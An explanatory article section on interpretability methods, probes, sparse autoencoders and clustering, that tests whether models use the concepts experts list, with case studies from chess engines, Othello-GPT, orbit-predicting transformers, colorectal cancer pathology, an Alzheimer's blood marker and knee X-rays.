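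A low score can also come from a real difference between the model and the list. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied Stockfish 14.1, which contains both a handwritten evaluation function and a small neural network that plays better. They computed 13 handwritten terms for 100,000 positions and predicted the network's evaluation from a weighted sum of them. According to their text, the terms explained less than 50% of the variation, but their table suggests a higher figure. The table divides the explained variation among the terms using Shapley values, which average each term's contribution over all combinations of the others and should add up to the total explained. They add up to 1.00 for the handwritten function, as expected, and to about 0.75 for the network. On either figure, the list leaves a substantial part of the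 network's evaluation unexplained.

King safety accounted for 0.086 of the variation in the handwritten evaluation but only 0.019 in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. The handwritten function often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, while the network judged the attack more realistically. They conclude that the network has found a better way to evaluate king safety. This conclusion is less secure than the numbers because it rests on reading selected positions, but it fits the network's greater playing strength. An expert list can name the right concept even when the formula used to measure it is wrong, so a researcher who inferred from the numbers alone that the network neglects the king could be mistaken.

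They also ran probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The probe score for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation of endgames known to be hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while the score for "space", the least important term for the network's evaluation, barely changed.

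### Shuffled starting positions

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chess model's concepts depend on familiar positions. It uses Chess960, in which the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorised openings are of little use. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers took 1,500 standard positions from an existing test suite and focused on six of the suite's concepts. They then collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, annotated by strong players. They trained three kinds of probe on the standard positions and tested them on both the standard and the Chess960 positions.

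| Concept | Sparse concept vector, standard | Sparse concept vector, Chess960 | Drop in points | Drop for logistic probe | Drop for small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
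| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10 to 20% drop in accuracy. In their table, the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points and average 7.6, and only four of the 18 reach 10 points. Even as a share of the original accuracy, they range from 2% to 15%. Accuracy falls in all 18 comparisons, so some drop is probably real, but the three probes were tested on the same few positions, so their results don't count as separate confirmations.

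The researchers conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. The drop alone can't establish this, because it could come from the probes. A probe trained on standard positions may have learned features that accompany an outpost in standard chess but not in Chess960, even if the model represents outposts equally well in both. Training new probes on Chess960 would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers' new probes were less accurate than the transferred ones in half the comparisons and more accurate in the other half. But they were trained on at most 40 examples of each concept, so their low scores may only reflect a shortage of data.

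Another weakness is that each position is apparently labelled with only one concept, since there are 240 positions in all and 40 for each of six concepts. A position chosen for its knight outpost may also have an open file, and would then be wrongly labelled as a negative example for open files. Computed concepts avoid this problem, but this study used human annotations.

Such models also seem to generalise better in play than the memorisation claim suggests. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained to imitate chess moves. The model reliably followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data. Its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960, but against players on the website Lichess it was almost as strong there as in standard chess.

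### Do the deep layers turn "alien"?

Lomasov and colleagues also claim that the model begins by thinking like a human and ends by thinking like an alien. They infer this from probe accuracy, which was usually 70% to 85% in layers 2 to 5 but only 50% to 65% by layer 15.

High probe accuracy in layer 2 is weak evidence of human-like thinking because the early layers are close to the board encoding, which already contains the position of every pawn. If a probe on the encoding itself reached 80%, the layer 2 score would reflect how researchers encode chess positions. Lomasov and colleagues report no such baseline. It matters because, in both AlphaZero and Stockfish, some concepts were easy to read from the input and others became readable only after several layers of computation.

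Low accuracy in layer 15 has an ordinary explanation too. In AlphaZero, the scores for threats and for imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks use these concepts and then discard them, or convert them into a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the transformer, the researchers took the activations at the token that represents the chosen move. Near the end of the network, that token mainly has to hold what the model needs to rate the move, so a separate record of the pawn structure may no longer be useful.

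A different way of measuring late layers gives a less mysterious picture. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They passed the activations from each of its 15 layers straight to the output stage to see which moves that layer would favour. Then they used Stockfish 8's terms to describe those moves:

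concept preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept if it is played)

Suppose one move raises king safety by 40 and another lowers it by 20. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, its preference for king safety is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, the preference rises to 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25. This measure doesn't require the layer to represent king safety in a readable form, because it uses only the layer's move probabilities and each move's effect on king safety.

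In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, and the late layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. A chess player would recognise this shift as caution. It also explained why Leela failed 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output preferred another, usually a quiet move instead of a sacrifice. Using ordinary positions and no puzzles, the researchers calculated a direction that lowers the preference for reducing threats. When they added it at layer 13, Leela solved 71.7% of those puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the result for random directions.

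This is causal evidence that the late layers respond to something close to a listed concept. It is weaker evidence that caution had overridden a solution already found, because the same change also let the engine solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the engine bolder should help with many of them regardless of why it had failed. Leela is a different network from the one Lomasov and colleagues studied, but the result shows that layers near the output can still reflect preferences that a human list describes.

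### A benefit rule with six conditions

In chess nobody can write down the full rule for a good position. Trevor Bench-Capon could do so in 1993, because he invented the rule himself. His fictional benefit pays pensioners for the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
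- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have capital of no more than £3,000
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient

Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. Small neural networks trained on 2,400 cases decided new cases with 98.75% to 99.25% accuracy but did not learn the conditions on age and distance.

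*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added a separate test for each of those two conditions. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex decide the answer. The distance test works the same way. The table shows the range of accuracy across networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

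| Test cases | Trained on 2,400 cases | Trained on 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 98.9–99.0% | 99.8% |
| Ineligible applicants fail exactly one condition | 71.0–72.6% | 81.0–83.5% |
| Only age and sex matter | 50.5–53.2% | 60.2–65.0% |
| Only distance and type of patient matter | 50.0–50.1% | 64.2–66.5% |

The result in the last row of the middle column is no better than guessing. The networks could ignore distance and still score 99% because the ineligible applicants in the ordinary mix fail about four conditions on average. When the researchers designed an applicant to fail on distance, they left her other features random. The chance that she is the patient's spouse, is in the UK, has little enough capital and has paid her contributions is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 × 3/16, or about 1.4%. In nearly every such case, she fails at least one of those four conditions and so is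 ineligible whatever her distance. Bench-Capon had found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

Changing the kind of data helped with the two neglected conditions much more than adding twenty times as much of the same kind, which helped only a little. Steging and colleagues trained other networks on cases in which each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition, so none of the six is redundant. With 2,400 of these cases, accuracy on the two special tests rose by roughly 30 percentage points. With 50,000, the networks' answers switched at the right ages, 60 for women and 65 for men, and accuracy on cases with a single failed condition reached about 98%. The networks also learned both conditions almost perfectly when the researchers removed everything else from the rule. This shows that they could learn the two conditions, and had failed to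 because they could decide most of the original cases without them.

The researchers then tested a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. These rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on only 500 cases reached 98% to 99% accuracy on the ordinary test. On a special test of imputability (whether the act can be attributed to the person), they scored 91% to 94%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. This conflicts with the accuracy figures, which imply errors in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. Either way, the networks largely ignored a condition of the law while answering almost every ordinary case correctly.

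Running these tests requires someone who can construct cases in which one condition alone decides the answer, but it doesn't require access to activations. Testing the triage model on messages where neck stiffness is the only warning sign uses the same method, but without a complete rule, the physicians could not be sure that nothing else in a message matters.

### Othello: the right content in the wrong terms

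In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the rules or the state of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games couldn't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version trained without the games that began with one of them still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full test set.

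The obvious list of concepts for this task has one entry per square, stating whether the square is black, white or empty. A simple program can replay the moves and label every square correctly. Linear probes still had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% to 29% for probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

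*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe for black, white and empty was at most 75.0% accurate, but one for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracies, and a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the model.

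The arithmetic shows why the wording matters so much. Write ownership as 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = ownership × turn

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations hold ownership and turn along two separate directions, black discs lie at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and white discs at (1,−1) and (−1,1). No straight line separates the two colours, just as none separated the striped animals from the plain ones in the earlier example. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply the two numbers and so recover the colour. The model has little need for colour itself, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once each disc is "mine" or "yours".

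The list had the right content, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of terms. The linear probe failed because the researchers chose the wrong terms. A clinic could make the same mistake by probing for severe pain when the triage model tracks whether a headache is worse than usual for the patient.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a chosen square and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. With the activations unchanged, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors for that board. The average was 0.10 after they flipped a disc's ownership and 0.02 after they erased a disc. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the model first updates its representation of the board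 and then uses it to find legal moves.

That account is incomplete for the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the model may have a shorter method that doesn't need the complete board. The board directions still affected its predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model uses both methods together.

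*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to seven families of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues got a less favourable result from a different kind of test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned Othello models on a small sample, and checked whether the models made the same prediction for two different games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. Models tended to treat boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

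The two findings are compatible, because a model may use a concept for one purpose without using it for every new one. Nanda and colleagues showed that a model with fixed weights uses its internal representation of the board to find legal moves, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether further training on an unrelated task builds on that representation.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues ran their main experiment on planetary motion, where the correct theory is more than three centuries old. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as sequences of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

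F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, a little further training should be enough for it to predict this force.

After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

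Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb that don't generalise. But the comparison may be unfair, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a sequence of positions may not contain enough information to work out the force. That could explain a poor estimate of the force's size, but not errors in its direction, which is always towards the sun.

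Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the published model's vectors for these bins, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely cannot accurately compute the distances it needs to calculate the force.

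They then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet and the same sun throughout, and gave the models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The probe results depended on how many past positions a model could use.

| Past positions available | Forces, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the activations held the length and width of the orbit and the direction in which it points. These are the quantities in Johannes Kepler's older description of planetary motion, in which each planet follows an ellipse. A model can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve without calculating any force. With two positions it cannot fit an ellipse that way, but it can use the approximation

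next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a model limited to two positions would benefit from computing the force.

The models that encoded Kepler's ellipses also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, because a fit to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise. If physicists had listed only Newton's quantities, these models would have scored worse on the list than the models that used two positions, even though their theory was sound and they were better at the task.

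The evidence for both theories comes from probes, so it shows what the models encode more clearly than how they make predictions. An R² of 0.9 is also high, so the two kinds of model are less distinct than their names imply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces would predict better in situations unlike its training data. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict one planet's path around one sun, but a model predicting how two heavy planets pull on each other would need something closer to Newton's law.

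## What if the model relies on a sound concept that experts never listed?

Anyone who probed the orbit models only for Newton's forces would have found a poor match and missed the ellipses. A poor match is often the first sign that a model relies on something the experts didn't list.

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case. Its network estimates a patient's risk of dying from stage II or III colorectal cancer using only microscope slides of the tumour. Nine standard clinical features, including age, the depth of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variance in the network's risk scores.

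Such a low figure doesn't prove that the network has found anything new. The nine features leave out several signs that pathologists already use, such as tumour budding, in which small groups of cancer cells break away at the tumour's edge. Doctors also record depth in a few broad categories, so the network may be responding to finer differences in depth that those categories miss. Some of the unexplained variance could be noise, but not all of it, because adding the network's score to the clinical features raised the AUC for five-year survival by 0.055 in one group of patients and 0.038 in another.

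The headache clinic should likewise try finer versions and combinations of its four concepts before it looks for a fifth. If these versions and combinations still predict little of the triage model's output, which is a sign of low completeness, the clinic needs a way to search for concepts that nobody has named.

### Searching without a list

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. Other methods extract candidate concepts from the model's activations, and experts name them afterwards.

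One such method is clustering, in which researchers run many inputs through a network and group those with similar activations. Experts then look at examples from each group and describe what they share. To find which groups matter, researchers test how well the amount of each group in an input predicts the model's output.

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidates in the form of features, and attribution ranks them by their estimated effect on the output. A common estimate is

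attribution = activation of the feature × rate at which the output rises with that feature

Suppose a feature for pain that worsens on the stairs has an activation of 2, and urgency rises by 0.15 for each unit of activation, so the feature's attribution is 0.3. A feature for polite wording with an activation of 5 and a rate of 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.05, although it is more active. These estimates assume that the rates stay constant, so researchers should also remove the pain feature and see whether urgency falls.

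Researchers can also compare inputs or actions that the model treats differently. The clinic could collect pairs of messages that report the same listed symptoms but get different urgency scores, then look for a direction that separates the messages with higher scores from those with lower scores. In chess, researchers can compare the line of play a program chooses with those it rejects.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders recover concepts people already know (*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They trained the autoencoders on the activations of DINOv3, a general image model, without object labels. For 26% of the object types in a set of labelled scenes, at least one autoencoder feature ranked the parts of images showing that object reasonably well (average precision of at least 0.3). The figure was 3% for k-means,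 a standard clustering method, and 8% for each of two methods that split activations into additive components. A newer autoencoder design reached 58%.

Another experiment used butterflies of two species that have evolved to look almost identical. The researchers ranked features by how well they separated the two:

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

A feature with an AUC of 0.95 would score 0.9. In all three pairs of subspecies, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart. Between 60% and 100% of the top five features did, as judged by a co-author who specialises in these butterflies.

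Common fish body parts were much easier to recover than rare ones. This is a serious limitation for medicine, where a decisive sign may appear in very few records. Beattie and colleagues also tested only the rediscovery of known traits and left the search for unknown ones to future work.

### Are sparse autoencoders better for unknown concepts?

Simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders in the large tests of detection and steering described earlier. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these tests used the autoencoders for the wrong task. In each test, the researchers chose a concept in advance and then tried to detect it or add it to the output. An ordinary probe starts with an advantage because an autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. A prompt is usually enough to make a language model write about a chosen topic.

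Both alternatives require knowing which concept to look for. For someone who doesn't, a sparse autoencoder provides a list of features short enough to search but specific enough to be informative. Peng and colleagues cite a study of what makes people click on news headlines, in which hypotheses from autoencoder features were statistically significant more often than those from language-model prompts, topic models or short word sequences. An unreliable feature also does less harm when it is used only to suggest a concept, because researchers can then label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature.

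The argument explains much of the evidence, but the distinction is not absolute, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of good results with known concepts. The argument also covers two different goals, learning about people and learning about the model. A feature that predicts clicks on headlines reveals something about readers. To show that a triage model relies on an unlisted concept, researchers would need a feature that changes the model's answers.

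Nor is an autoencoder always necessary. The researchers who studied colorectal cancer found their unlisted concept by clustering.

### Tumour cells next to fat

Wulczyn and colleagues cut the slides into small patches and sorted them into 200 clusters. They used activations from a separate network that measures how similar two images look, so the clusters alone give no information about the risk model. To connect the two, they used a regression to predict each patient's risk score from the amount of each cluster in the slides. All 200 clusters explained 73% of the variance in risk scores in one group of 1,239 patients and 80% in another of 738. Ten of the clusters explained 57% and 61%, respectively.

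With so many clusters, some of the fit could be due to chance. Two hundred meaningless features would explain about 27% of the variance among 738 patients. The researchers therefore reported an adjusted figure:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the number of features. For 200 meaningless features, the adjustment reduces the expected result to zero. The clusters still had an advantage over the clinical features because they came from the same slides that the network took as input.

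One cluster's patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. They showed small groups of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers named the cluster the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer cells invading blood or lymph vessels, a well-known bad sign, had an average score of 1.03.

The patch scores are better evidence of use than the regression. The network averages its representations of a patient's patches before it computes the risk, so a patch with a high score directly raises the patient's total. The scores don't show which part of the image matters. The network might respond to the fat, to the abnormal cells or to the lack of fibrous tissue between them. Testing edited patches with the fat replaced would help separate these possibilities.

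In the second group of patients, the amount of TAF in a patient's slides predicted five-year survival nearly as well as the full network did (an AUC of 0.682 against 0.686). The gap was wider in the first group (0.661 against 0.698). TAF also predicted survival among patients whose tumours had all reached the same depth category, T3. This suggests that TAF doesn't predict survival only because a tumour touching fat has grown deep into the bowel wall, which doctors already record.

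Clusters can also contain things that no pathologist would accept as a reason. One of the ten most informative clusters, which the network associated with low risk, included out-of-focus areas of the slides. The cluster's link to the risk score was statistically significant in the first group of patients but not in the second.

### Pathologists learn the feature

A concept that only a computer can detect would be hard to add to an expert's list. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore showed five people 200 patches and asked which contained TAF. Three people without training in this branch of pathology scored between 90% and 95.5%, and two pathologists scored 87% and 90.5%.

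Recognising a patch is easier than judging a whole case. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on 258 patients at an Italian hospital that had played no part in the discovery. Two pathologists studied example images and practised on other cases. They then examined all the tumour slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and recorded whether TAF was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

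The table compares each group with patients who had no TAF, after adjustment for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients died at twice the rate. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Amount of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
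| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread TAF predicted worse survival. In their main planned analysis, the researchers counted TAF as present if it appeared in several places or more. Patients with TAF by that definition died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but the interval of 0.95 to 3.62 included 1, which would mean no effect. The study recorded only 36 such deaths, too few for a precise estimate.

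In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether TAF was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. Pathologists routinely report invasion into lymph and blood vessels, yet earlier studies of it found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides. L'Imperio and colleagues note that they had only two pathologists, one hospital and little information about the tumours' genetics. Google, whose researchers helped to discover TAF, also funded part of the study and helped design and analyse it. Even so, the pathologists scored the slides without knowing the outcomes, and widespread TAF still predicted survival after adjustment for age, tumour grade and other known factors.

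Other pathologists had already noticed something similar by eye. They called it SARIFA, short for "stroma areactive invasion front areas", where tumour cells meet fat without the usual reaction in the surrounding tissue. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser et al., 2024) reviewed all the published TAF images and found that many showed SARIFA. In patients without SARIFA, TAF was not associated with worse outcomes.

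That result suggests that direct contact between tumour and fat may be what matters, and that TAF is a looser version of the same concept. A single group of patients can't settle this, because a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. The overlap makes it less likely that TAF is an accident of one hospital's slides. It also means TAF was less surprising to pathologists as a whole than to the researchers who found it.

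### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and never studied human games, so it may use ideas that no player has described. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to leading players.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the chosen line and along several rejected ones. They then looked for the vector v that

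minimises the sum of the absolute values of its entries

subject to v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line) at every move

The first condition keeps most entries at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is merely better than its neighbours. (As printed, a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality, so anyone repeating the method has to require a positive margin.)

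Suppose there are two activations, and their values in the chosen line exceed those in the rejected line by (2, 1) after the first move and (3, −1) after the second. With a required margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first activation and gives 1 for the first move and 1.5 for the second. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

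Many vectors found this way describe a single position or a familiar idea, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

- **Teachability:** they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. This student had initially agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of cases. A useful concept should help it with the positions it hasn't seen, and help more than training on random positions does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
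- **Novelty:** they ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from either set, and kept the concept if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares games, not what players know, so an idea could pass as novel even if grandmasters understand it well and rarely get the chance to play it.

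The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results don't identify the players.

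| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Their results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

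A bigger difficulty is that the researchers had a control condition for the AI student but not for the grandmasters. They also trained the student on random positions, to separate learning the concept from learning in general. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may start to look for stranger moves without having learned the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

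The players' comments give some idea of what the concepts were like. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the natural square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but their combination in that position surprised the grandmaster. After studying this concept, the same player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

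The study suggests that top players can learn something from the examples the method produces. It is too small to show which of the 13 concepts they learned, and it doesn't show whether they learned a concept or a general preference for AlphaZero's style. A larger study could give half the players solutions to unrelated puzzles and test everyone on the same new positions.

### An Alzheimer's blood test

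In medicine, a concept that a model uses but experts never listed may suggest a new test. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes an attempt to find such a concept with the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. A classifier using Pleiades's activations could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it.

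Earlier research on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. The researchers could use probes on the last layer of Pleiades to predict both a fragment's methylation and its length, so the classifier might have relied on either. To find out which, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and ranked its features by attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

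The researchers then tested fragment length without the large model. They computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept 11 that repeatedly proved useful when they resampled the training data. They used these 11 in a simple logistic regression to predict Alzheimer's. They trained it on 81 people from one Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease, and tested it on 25 people from another group. They built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA had come from.

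| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the test included only 25 people. Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval lies above 0.5. But it could be barely better than chance or close to perfect, and its interval overlaps heavily with methylation's. The data therefore don't show that length is the better marker, or that adding methylation helps. On a separate Parkinson's disease dataset, the combined classifier scored 0.51, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

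Goodfire also warns that fragment length may track the disease itself or correlate with a confounder. For example, if one clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage changed the fragments, the model could learn to detect storage time. The second group of participants offers some protection because its samples came from another study, but it would not help if both studies had the same difference in how they handled patients' and volunteers' samples.

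Fragment length is a new class of marker only for Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers have studied it for years for early detection, and biologists know why certain lengths are common. DNA winds around proteins in units, and a stretch of 167 base pairs is one unit plus its connecting piece. The model's contribution was a reason to try a known measurement on another disease.

### What the knee scale missed

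Radiologists have long graded arthritis in knee X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. In the United States, Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients whose knees get the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale may miss causes of pain that are visible in the image. The scale dates from the 1950s and is based on a group of only white patients, according to The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*.

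*An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tested the second explanation by training a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would probably have learned to overlook the same things they did. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from a long-running American study of people with knee arthritis or at high risk of it, with 2,877 people used for training and 1,295 for validation.

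The researchers measured the gap in average pain between Black patients and others, before and after adjusting for the severity of the arthritis. According to slides published by the National Academies, adjusting for the standard grade reduced the gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%. The second reduction was 4.7 times the first, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 11.8. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education.

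The network's score suggests that much of these patients' pain comes from the knee, although their low grades had suggested otherwise. This could affect their care, because doctors consider the severity of the arthritis when they decide whom to offer a knee replacement. A patient in severe pain with a low X-ray grade may not get the operation.

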